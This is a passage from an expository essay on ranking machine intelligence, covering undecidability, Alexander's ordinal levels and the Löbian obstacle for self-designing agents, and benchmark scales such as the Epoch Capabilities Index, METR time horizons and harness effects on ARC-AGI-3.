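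A score above 0.6 on the universal intelligence scale is such a trait. Suppose that some agent G scores above 0.6, and that a program R could always determine whether an agent does. To find out whether an arbitrary program P ever stops, a programmer could write an agent that runs P and then, if P stops, behaves like G. This agent scores above 0.6 if P stops. Otherwise it never acts, and we can assume that it scores lower. Running R on this agent would therefore determine whether P stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so R can't exist. This obstacle is separate from the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity, and it would remain even if someone supplied a complete list of complexities.

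In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that this reasoning may not apply to intelligence. Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, and Fox thinks intelligence also depends on how efficiently the program computes it. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, he suggests, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers were. If running time counts, two programs with the same inputs and outputs can differ in intelligence, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that intelligence is undecidable. Fox therefore rejects a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no general method can decide whether a machine is intelligent. He doesn't claim that such a method exists, and says the question will stay open until there is a more complete definition of intelligence.

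A speed requirement doesn't by itself make a trait decidable. For any program P, someone could write a second program that runs P for as many steps as its input has characters. If P stops within those steps, the second program wastes a very long time before it answers, and otherwise it answers at once. The second program is therefore fast on every input exactly when P never stops. No general method can determine whether a program ever stops, so none can determine whether a program is always fast.

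Programs may still have levels, and it may still be possible to find the level of a particular program. Someone may be able to prove that one carefully designed agent outperforms another. A test with a fixed list of tasks and a deadline for each will always give a result, since the examiner only has to run the program and wait, but the result applies only to those tasks. In an intelligence explosion, a machine that designs its successor would need to show only that its own new design is better, which doesn't require a method that works for every possible program.

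## Can minds be ranked by ordinal numbers, and does that rule out an explosion?

A machine that designs its successor needs a reason to trust the new design, ideally a proof. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, ranked machines by the ordinal numbers they know about. He proved that a machine which knows another machine's code, and knows that the other believes nothing false, must rank above it. A designer that fully understood and trusted its successor would therefore outrank it, which Alexander took as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

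### Programs that print programs

Ordinals continue the whole numbers past infinity. After all the whole numbers comes ω (omega), the smallest infinite ordinal, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander introduces ordinals through a collection of computer programs with one rule, that a program belongs if everything it prints also belongs. A program's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

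A program that stops immediately without printing anything qualifies, because it has no output that could break the rule. Its ordinal is 0, and the others build on it.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | nothing | 0 |
| P₁ | P₀ | 1 |
| P₂ | P₁ | 2 |
| P_ω | P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on for ever | ω |
| P_ω+1 | P_ω | ω + 1 |
| P_ω·2 | P_ω, P_ω+1, P_ω+2 and so on for ever | ω·2 |

P_ω is only a line long, but its output never ends. It prints the text of P₀, wraps that text in a print command to make P₁, prints that, wraps it again, and continues. P_ω·2 does the same but starts from P_ω. A programmer could go on to ω·3, ω·4 and so on, then notice the pattern and write one program that prints programs for all of these. That program's ordinal is ω². ε₀ (epsilon-zero) comes much later, and is the first ordinal larger than every term in the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), ….

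An ordinal is computable if it is the ordinal of some program in the collection. There is no largest computable ordinal, and no program can print exactly the programs in the collection. By the rule, a program that did so would belong to the collection, so it would have to print itself. Its ordinal would then have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, although an increasing one can go on for ever. From ω, the first step down must be to a particular whole number, and if that number is a billion, at most a billion steps remain. From ω·2, the first step might be to ω + 5, which leaves at most five more steps before the sequence must drop to a whole number. This holds in general because every non-empty collection of ordinals has a lowest member, and an infinite decreasing sequence would have none. Fractions, by contrast, can keep decreasing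 without end, as in ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

### The level of a knowing machine

To find a machine's level, Alexander imagines ordering it to list every fact it knows about such programs and about what other machines know, then cutting off its senses so that it does nothing else for eternity. A real machine might refuse, or deliberately list falsehoods such as "1 = 0", and he admits that he can say little about such machines. His idealised machine lists only truths and knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and a Turing machine could generate the same list.

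The machine's level is the smallest ordinal above every computable ordinal for which it knows a program. The machine must know that the program belongs to the collection, not just print it. A machine that recognised programs for all the whole numbers, but for nothing larger, would be at level ω.

Any two machines can be compared in this way, and a higher level always exists because each machine's level is a computable ordinal. The levels also avoid a weakness of Legg and Hutter's scores, which depend on the choice of programming language. A machine that can translate between two languages, and knows that the translation is correct, has the same level in both. Alexander doubts that minds form a total order, but he compares his levels to IQ scores, which psychologists find useful anyway. He also notes that a machine with a higher level need not know everything that a lower one knows.

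Alexander calls this a measure of intelligence because naming larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalise. Anyone can go from ω + 1 to ω + 2, but getting to ω·2 requires a new idea, and getting from there to ω² requires another. He conjectures that each such leap requires strictly greater intelligence than the ones before.

The conjecture is plausible for someone who works everything out alone, but a machine can also get large ordinals from a teacher or from axioms it is given. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent knows that ε₀ is an ordinal because its mathematics professor said so. A program that mechanically lists every consequence of the standard axioms of set theory would be short, and, assuming the axioms are sound, it would rank equal to an idealised mathematician who relied on the same axioms. It would rank far above one who used only the axioms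 of arithmetic, which give a level of about ε₀. Yet the program has no way to pick out interesting theorems, and might take longer than the age of the universe to reach one.

Alexander conceded in a sequel, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. That name is more accurate because the measure covers only what a machine would eventually know about mathematics, not how fast it thinks or what it can do in the world.

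### The master designer

Alexander prefers ordinals to ordinary numbers because of how they bear on whether a series of machines, each significantly more intelligent than the last, must eventually overtake any given mind. The series automatically does so if intelligence is measured in whole numbers. It also does so if intelligence is measured in real numbers, which include fractions and decimals, as long as "significantly" means by at least 1. Chalmers used a minimum step of this kind to argue that a series of machines would far exceed human intelligence.

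Alexander thinks the choice of numbers should not decide the answer. He imagines a master designer that spends eternity building machines, each significantly more intelligent than the last, but deliberately keeps them all less intelligent than itself. Ordinals can represent this case. The machines could be at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the designer at ω. Each machine is then a full level above the last, but none reaches the designer's level.

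Real numbers are unsuitable here because they have the Archimedean property, which means that any positive number, however small, will exceed any given real number if added to itself enough times. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) extended this property to structures that aren't made of numbers and argued that real numbers can't accurately measure a structure that lacks it.

Real numbers work just as well as ordinals if only the order of minds matters. Labelling the master designer's machines ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, and the designer 1, puts them all in the right order, and all the computable ordinals can be relabelled with fractions without changing their order. But the example still undermines Chalmers's use of a minimum step, because that step guarantees reaching any given mind only if no mind is infinitely many steps away.

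### Knowing the code and trusting the machine

Suppose machine A knows the code of machine B and also knows that B is truthful, meaning that everything B knows is true. Alexander says that A then "totally endorses" B, and proves that A's level is higher than B's. In plain terms, the proof has five steps:

1. Because A knows B's code, it can write a program P that prints every program B would ever recognise as belonging to the collection.
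2. Because A knows that B is truthful, it knows that everything P prints really does belong.
3. By the rule that defines the collection, P therefore belongs too, and A knows this.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one above all the ordinals B knows, which is exactly B's level.
5. A's level is above every ordinal that A knows, so it is above B's level.

For example, if B recognises programs for all the whole numbers and nothing more, P has the ordinal ω, and A's level is at least ω + 1. A only has to paste B's code into a program that would simulate B. It never has to run B, so the proof works even if B is far too slow or complicated for A to simulate in practice.

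A chain of machines in which each totally endorses the next can therefore be any length but must end, because the levels fall at each step and cannot fall forever. Two machines also cannot endorse each other, and no machine can endorse itself, since a level would then have to be higher than itself. The logician William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that no machine of this kind can know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

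This corollary doesn't mention ordinals or levels. Alexander therefore recommends it to readers who reject his measure of intelligence.

### The argument against an explosion

Alexander's argument against an explosion applies the theorem to a machine that designs another. The designer presumably knows its product's code, and if it wants the product to be intelligent, it should make sure that the product believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer then totally endorses the product, so the product ranks lower. The best machine that a mind can design would therefore always rank below that mind, and Good's explosion could not begin. Even if one rejects the ranking, no series of such designs can go on forever. Alexander concludes only that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", though the argument would justify a stronger claim if its assumptions held.

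The weakest assumption is that the designer knows the product to be truthful. A designer can want a machine to be truthful, and even succeed in making it so, without knowing that it is. In the sequel, Alexander considers a machine that prints a copy of itself, which would be at the same level instead of a lower one. He answers that the machine can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know this about itself. This is correct, but it implies that a machine can make a successor with no drop in level if it doesn't insist on proof.

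A small change to the copy makes it rank higher than the original. Let A be a truthful machine that knows its own code. A builds B, which knows everything A knows, including A's code, plus a new axiom that everything A knows is true. This axiom is true, so B is also truthful. B now totally endorses A, so by Alexander's own theorem B ranks above A. B can build C in the same way, and so on indefinitely. A can't prove that B is truthful, but it can build B without a proof. Turing studied endless extensions of this kind in 1939.

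The series A, B, C rises without limit in Alexander's ranking, but nobody would call it an intelligence explosion, because each machine differs from its maker by a single axiom. The series refutes the claim that a machine can't design another machine at a higher level. It also makes the levels harder to accept as a measure of intelligence.

### Learning after construction

Alexander anticipates the objection that a product may also learn things its designer never knew. He replies that at any given moment the product will have made only finitely many observations, and someone could tell the designer exactly what they were. The designer would then know both the product's code and its observations, and would again rank above it.

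That reply compares the product with a later, better-informed version of its designer. Suppose a machine that knows nothing beyond ω² builds a learner. If a reliable mathematician tells the learner that ε₀ is an ordinal, the learner may then rank above its designer. The designer may move ahead again if it gets the same message and also trusts the mathematician. This shows only that the designer could catch up if it received everything its product had learned. An intelligence explosion requires the product to surpass the designer as it was when it built the product, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

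### Secrets between designers

Alexander allows one exception. Two machines could design a third together, with each writing part of the code and hiding that part from the other. Neither then knows the whole code, so the theorem doesn't apply to either. If the two machines trust each other, they can still both trust the third, which may rank above both of them.

Alexander developed this exception in the sequel, comparing it to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, under which no line of organisms can continue for ever with only one parent in each generation. Some plants seem to fertilise only themselves, but an accident such as a storm occasionally lets in pollen from another plant. Similarly, an endless line of truthful machines, each known by its makers to be truthful, would occasionally need a machine with more than one designer.

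Collaboration doesn't remove every limit. If a single founder built both designers, and could work out the code and truthfulness of their joint product from the designers' own code and truthfulness, the product would still rank below the founder, even if the designers kept secrets from each other.

The argument is also odd in that the product in this exception outranks its two designers only because they hide their code from each other and so cannot learn from what they have built. If they shared their code, the product would be the same program with the same level. But each designer would then know the whole code of a machine it trusts, so by the theorem its own level would rise above the product's.

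Alexander speculates that people who want robust AI might build a wide variety of machines, while people worried about losing control might build only one, which would limit how far it could reproduce. The second suggestion would be a poor safeguard, because the theorem allows machines to become more dangerous in practice while falling in his ranking. By his own account, descendants might be faster and better at solving problems than their ancestors even as their mathematical knowledge declined.

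### Machines that learn from data

The argument fits a designer that writes down a set of mathematical truths and derives a machine from them, but modern AI systems are made differently. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes AI's recent success to a shift from logic-based systems to statistical learning. Engineers who train a neural network have its complete code, including every connection strength, but they did not choose those strengths one by one and can't derive from them which mathematical claims the network will make.

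Such networks also make mistakes. A language model that sometimes makes a false mathematical claim isn't truthful in Alexander's sense, so the theorem can't be used to compare its makers' level with its own. Developers can test the model on thousands of problems and find that it is usually right, but they still won't know that it never errs.

Passing the network's output through a program that accepts only proofs from a fixed set of sound axioms would make the output truthful. If the network would eventually find every proof, the idealised level of the whole system would then depend only on the axioms. Most of what people would regard as progress in automated mathematics, such as finding difficult proofs faster, would therefore not change that level.

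### Trusting a successor by proof

Researchers on AI safety met a similar difficulty when they asked how a machine could be sure its successors would keep its goals. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the term "tiling" for an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered agents that act only after proving that the action serves their goal. To build a successor of the same kind, such an agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

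If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent must in effect prove that its own proofs are reliable. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules this out. It states that if a formal system T, covering basic arithmetic, proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. The reason is a consequence of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
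2. Add "S is false" to T as an extra axiom. The larger system can now prove that T does not prove S.
3. If T does not prove S, adding "S is false" creates no contradiction. The larger system can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So "S is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

An agent that could prove, for every statement, that its own proofs are reliable could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. An agent can still prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable, but then each generation can prove less than the last, much as levels fall in Alexander's chains.

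The obstacle constrains a designer that insists on proof. Good's argument requires machines that build better machines, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that the new machines are better or safe. A careless developer could ignore the obstacle, so it is a more serious problem for controlling an explosion than for starting one.

Several proposals weaken what the agent has to prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent approves each action. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean barring it from changing some of its code. The paper also credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each agent can use a proof to justify activating the next, and deductive power never falls below a set minimum.

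Such a series only appears to contradict Alexander's corollary, because the two concern different kinds of trust. Alexander explains that known examples of endless descending chains of theories work only for languages weaker than the one his machines use. A contributor to the forum discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* similarly notes that one design trusts its own soundness only for Π1 goals, which have the form "for every *x* …", such as never causing a particular accident. Whether a program belongs to Alexander's collection is a harder question than any in the arithmetical hierarchy. Each agent in an endless series might therefore trust its successors to avoid such an accident without trusting their claims about ordinals.

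Goals with no deadline are difficult even for these agents. The basic version of the design in the forum discussion splits a goal into separate conditions for each moment. Adding ordinals lets it handle some goals of the form "do this eventually", but others remain difficult because of the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, each agent leaves a task to its successor, confident that someone will do it, and nobody ever does. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, restricted the environment instead, and showed that some agents can license successors like themselves if their world has a suitable causal structure and they can prove some basic facts about it.

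*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, another forum post, rejects the problem. It argues that an agent must believe its own logic is sound before it can act on any proof, and that this belief, held outside the logic, extends to other agents' proofs. People do treat proofs this way, but the argument drops the original requirement that the agent prove its successor trustworthy before building it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It finds that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences, and it offers two replacements that avoid this.

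An agent could also rely on probabilities instead of proof, since Löb's theorem doesn't hold for them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define trust as having no wish to modify the other agent. They show that an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, by expected benefit, never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already planned everything never needs to trust a later decision. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had argued that a useful theory must cover agents that can't predict what their successors will do.

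Demski and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for an agent that chooses one action at a time. This version assumes that the agent's separate decisions fit together well, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They describe all their results as sketches. Both theorems show only that an agent has no reason to change itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the harder problem of an AI system building a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful.

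## Do measured AI systems fall into ordered levels?

The formal rankings of minds describe idealised machines, and nobody can calculate where a real AI system stands in them. Researchers compare real systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some researchers sort AI models into named levels, and others combine the scores into one number. These scales differ in the kind of order they give and in where they place humans.

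### Levels defined by comparison with people

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed six "Levels of AGI". Their table classifies a system by how well it performs compared with people and by whether it is narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts this table.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
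|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to people |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
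| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Rating systems by both performance and generality gives a partial order. Deep Blue has higher performance and ChatGPT has greater generality, so neither ranks above the other. General systems alone could form a total order, but only with a rule for combining tasks, because a model might outperform 99% of skilled adults at programming and only 30% at planning a journey. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks, or how many, a system must perform at a given level to earn that level.

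Their scheme spreads human ability over Levels 1 to 4, so no single level represents human ability. Level 5 covers everything better than the best person, so a machine only slightly better than that would share a level with the machines Kurzweil expects in 2045.

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), still finds that discussions of AGI lack empirical grounding. It proposes a list of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match, which gives each system a profile of abilities instead of a single rating. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) converts such a profile into levels. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, passes the threshold for that family. A system that reasons very well but has a poor memory therefore stays at the level of its memory. This rule needs no weights, because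 it doesn't add up scores, but someone still has to decide which memory score corresponds to which reasoning score, so the thresholds are as much a matter of choice as weights would be.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems as a percentage. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results.

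| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so it ranks higher whatever weight each ability gets. If each of two models did better in some abilities, their ranking would depend on the choice to weight all ten equally.

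The human level on this scale is 100%. Because no ability can contribute more than 10 points, excellent mathematical ability can't make up for a lack of memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also concludes that a system with a jagged profile does not qualify, and criticizes the definition for leaving unclear whether responding well to prompts is enough. The bigger limitation for Kurzweil's purposes is that the scale stops at the human level, so it could show machines catching up with people but not passing them.

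### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, has no upper limit. It combines results from many benchmarks because any single benchmark is informative only for a while. A benchmark can't separate two models if it is so easy that both get nearly everything right, or so hard that both get nothing right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each AI model *m* has one number for its capability, C_m. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

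score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 4, a model half a unit more capable should score 88%, and a model half a unit less capable 12%.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because the benchmarks overlap in which models they cover.

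The predictions depend only on differences between capability and difficulty, so they stay the same if we add the same amount to every C and D. They also stay the same if we multiply every C and D by a constant and divide the slopes by that constant. An interval scale permits exactly these changes, so the index is an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius. Epoch AI fixes the scale of the public version by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

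Those equal intervals come from the choice of curve, an objection that the forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes. If we write c for e^C and d for e^D, the formula becomes score = c^α/(c^α + d^α), which fits every benchmark result equally well. The best models' steady improvement of 0.55 a year in the original units then becomes exponential growth of 73% a year. The 73% is also arbitrary, since stretching the original scale would change it. Cunningham and colleagues used an exponential version of the index, and benchmark scores alone can't show whether it is better than the linear one.

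The same doubt applies to evidence of acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for acceleration. When they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time.

The index is more reliable as a ranking, although the ranking depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would roughly double its weight. Ho and colleagues state that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. Still, their formula explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a programming benchmark and overestimates several Claude models' scores on a benchmark that tests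 recognising places in photographs.

The index has no human score, so it could not show when a model had passed the human level, however high the model's score rose.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which uses people instead of models to measure tasks. The researchers timed skilled people on each task, then had an AI agent attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

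The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed 80% of the time, is shorter than the 50% horizon and can rank agents differently. Suppose agent A has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour, while agent B's are two hours and one hour. A ranks above B on the 50% horizon but below it on the 80% horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the two horizons show very similar trends, so the choice between them affects comparisons of individual models more than the overall trend. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

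An agent can fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult it is for an AI.

Time horizons are measured in hours, which form a ratio scale, but an agent with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as intelligent. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with each additional 0.19 units corresponding to a doubling of the horizon. Linear growth in the score therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and the models come in nearly the same order on both scales.

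METR warns against treating eight hours, the length of a working day, as the human level. The people who set the times are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the code would often be quicker. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, and METR found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. For most tasks, METR averages only the successful human attempts, so the times don't reflect how often people fail.

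The choice of tasks matters even more. The suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons for these activities also grew exponentially, but from different starting points. METR expects a model's horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so the same AI could have a horizon of days for one kind of work and minutes for another.

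The best models now exceed what METR's test can reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If an agent rarely fails, it is hard to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on earlier models. Because the correction affected recent models more, it also changed the apparent speed of progress.

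### Is there one general factor?

One number can describe AI models well only if their results on different tests are correlated. Psychologists have studied such correlations in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Researchers look for a few such factors, hidden quantities that could account for the correlations between many tests.

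Early studies disagreed about which factors underlie language models' capabilities. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Comprehension was the largest, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor, but a statistical model with only that factor fitted their data badly. Adding a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing improved the fit.

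Later analyses also found one dominant factor. They include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

| Study | AI models | Tests | Largest factor's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of the variance the tests share |
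| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares are not strictly comparable because the studies used different statistical methods. The shares also depend on the sample. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that AI models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A sample that mixes old and new models may therefore show a strong general factor even if models of the same age have very different strengths.

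Benchmarks that share a strong factor can still rank many models differently. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of 17 benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation put nearly one in four pairs of models in opposite orders.

Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern after removing the general factor. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls the pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at the high end and GPT-5 was at the low end. Epoch AI also suggests two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but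 developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent one.

In an intelligence explosion, a machine that gets better at AI research would also get better at everything else if one ability governs them all. If developers have to improve each ability separately, the machine could become an excellent AI researcher without improving much at anything else. Chalmers saw this weak link between a self-amplifying capacity and the capacities people care about.

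*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures abilities separately. In its method, as described in *Scales++* (2025), a language model rates every test question from 0 to 5 on each of 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A system's level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time. The resulting profile helps predict success on new questions and doesn't depend on which other models took the test. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses the same approach, factor studies conflict partly because their tests cover too narrow a range of abilities.

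These profiles give only a partial order, and they contain no human level by design, because the scales don't refer to any population.

### Two leading models in opposite orders

At the top of the rankings, the order of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both from September 2026, depends on the benchmarks used. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on the ECI and Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 leads on a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks. Astra also trails on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, in the table OpenAI published with the model and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces.

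| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, general | 166 | 164 |
| ECI, software engineering | 164 | 167 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, earlier version | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, later version | 53 | 53 |

Neither model is better at everything, so ranking one above the other requires choosing how to weight the benchmarks. The last two rows show scores on two versions of one such weighting, the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks and comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Astra was 4.5 points behind on the earlier version and level on the later one.

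Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead on the ECI, with a record score of 174 in November. Its lead over Astra is eight points, much larger than the previous lead of two. Fable may well therefore outperform Astra on most benchmarks, but its higher general score doesn't guarantee that it does so on all of them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a measure of intelligence that needs no benchmarks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. On a fixed text, every model gets one number, so any two can be compared and the scores give a total order. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but notes that the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a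 model learns from large amounts of text. It therefore leaves out much of what makes newer models more useful. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 had hardly better perplexity than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, because most of the progress in between came from later stages of training. Models from different developers also split text into different pieces, which makes their scores hard to compare.

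### One model with two scores

A model can get very different scores on the same benchmark depending on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 puts the test-taker in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

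The two runs used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than its score in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

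OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is the fair comparison. Astra is far ahead with either score, but the size of its lead depends on which one is used.

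It is unclear which harness measures Astra's intelligence. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly, and nobody would consider that a fair test of her ability. But if a developer adapts a harness to a benchmark, a model may score higher on that benchmark without doing better elsewhere. A score always reflects both a model and its equipment, just as Wiedermann's cognitive systems included both an astronomer and a telescope.

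ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The human level here is the median number of actions that one group of volunteers took in unfamiliar games.

### Which people, and at which tasks?

The human reference on the scales so far has been skilled adults, a well-educated adult, contractors with five years' experience or the median volunteer. These can't all mark the same level, because some people are more able than others. Another problem is that people and AI models find different things difficult.

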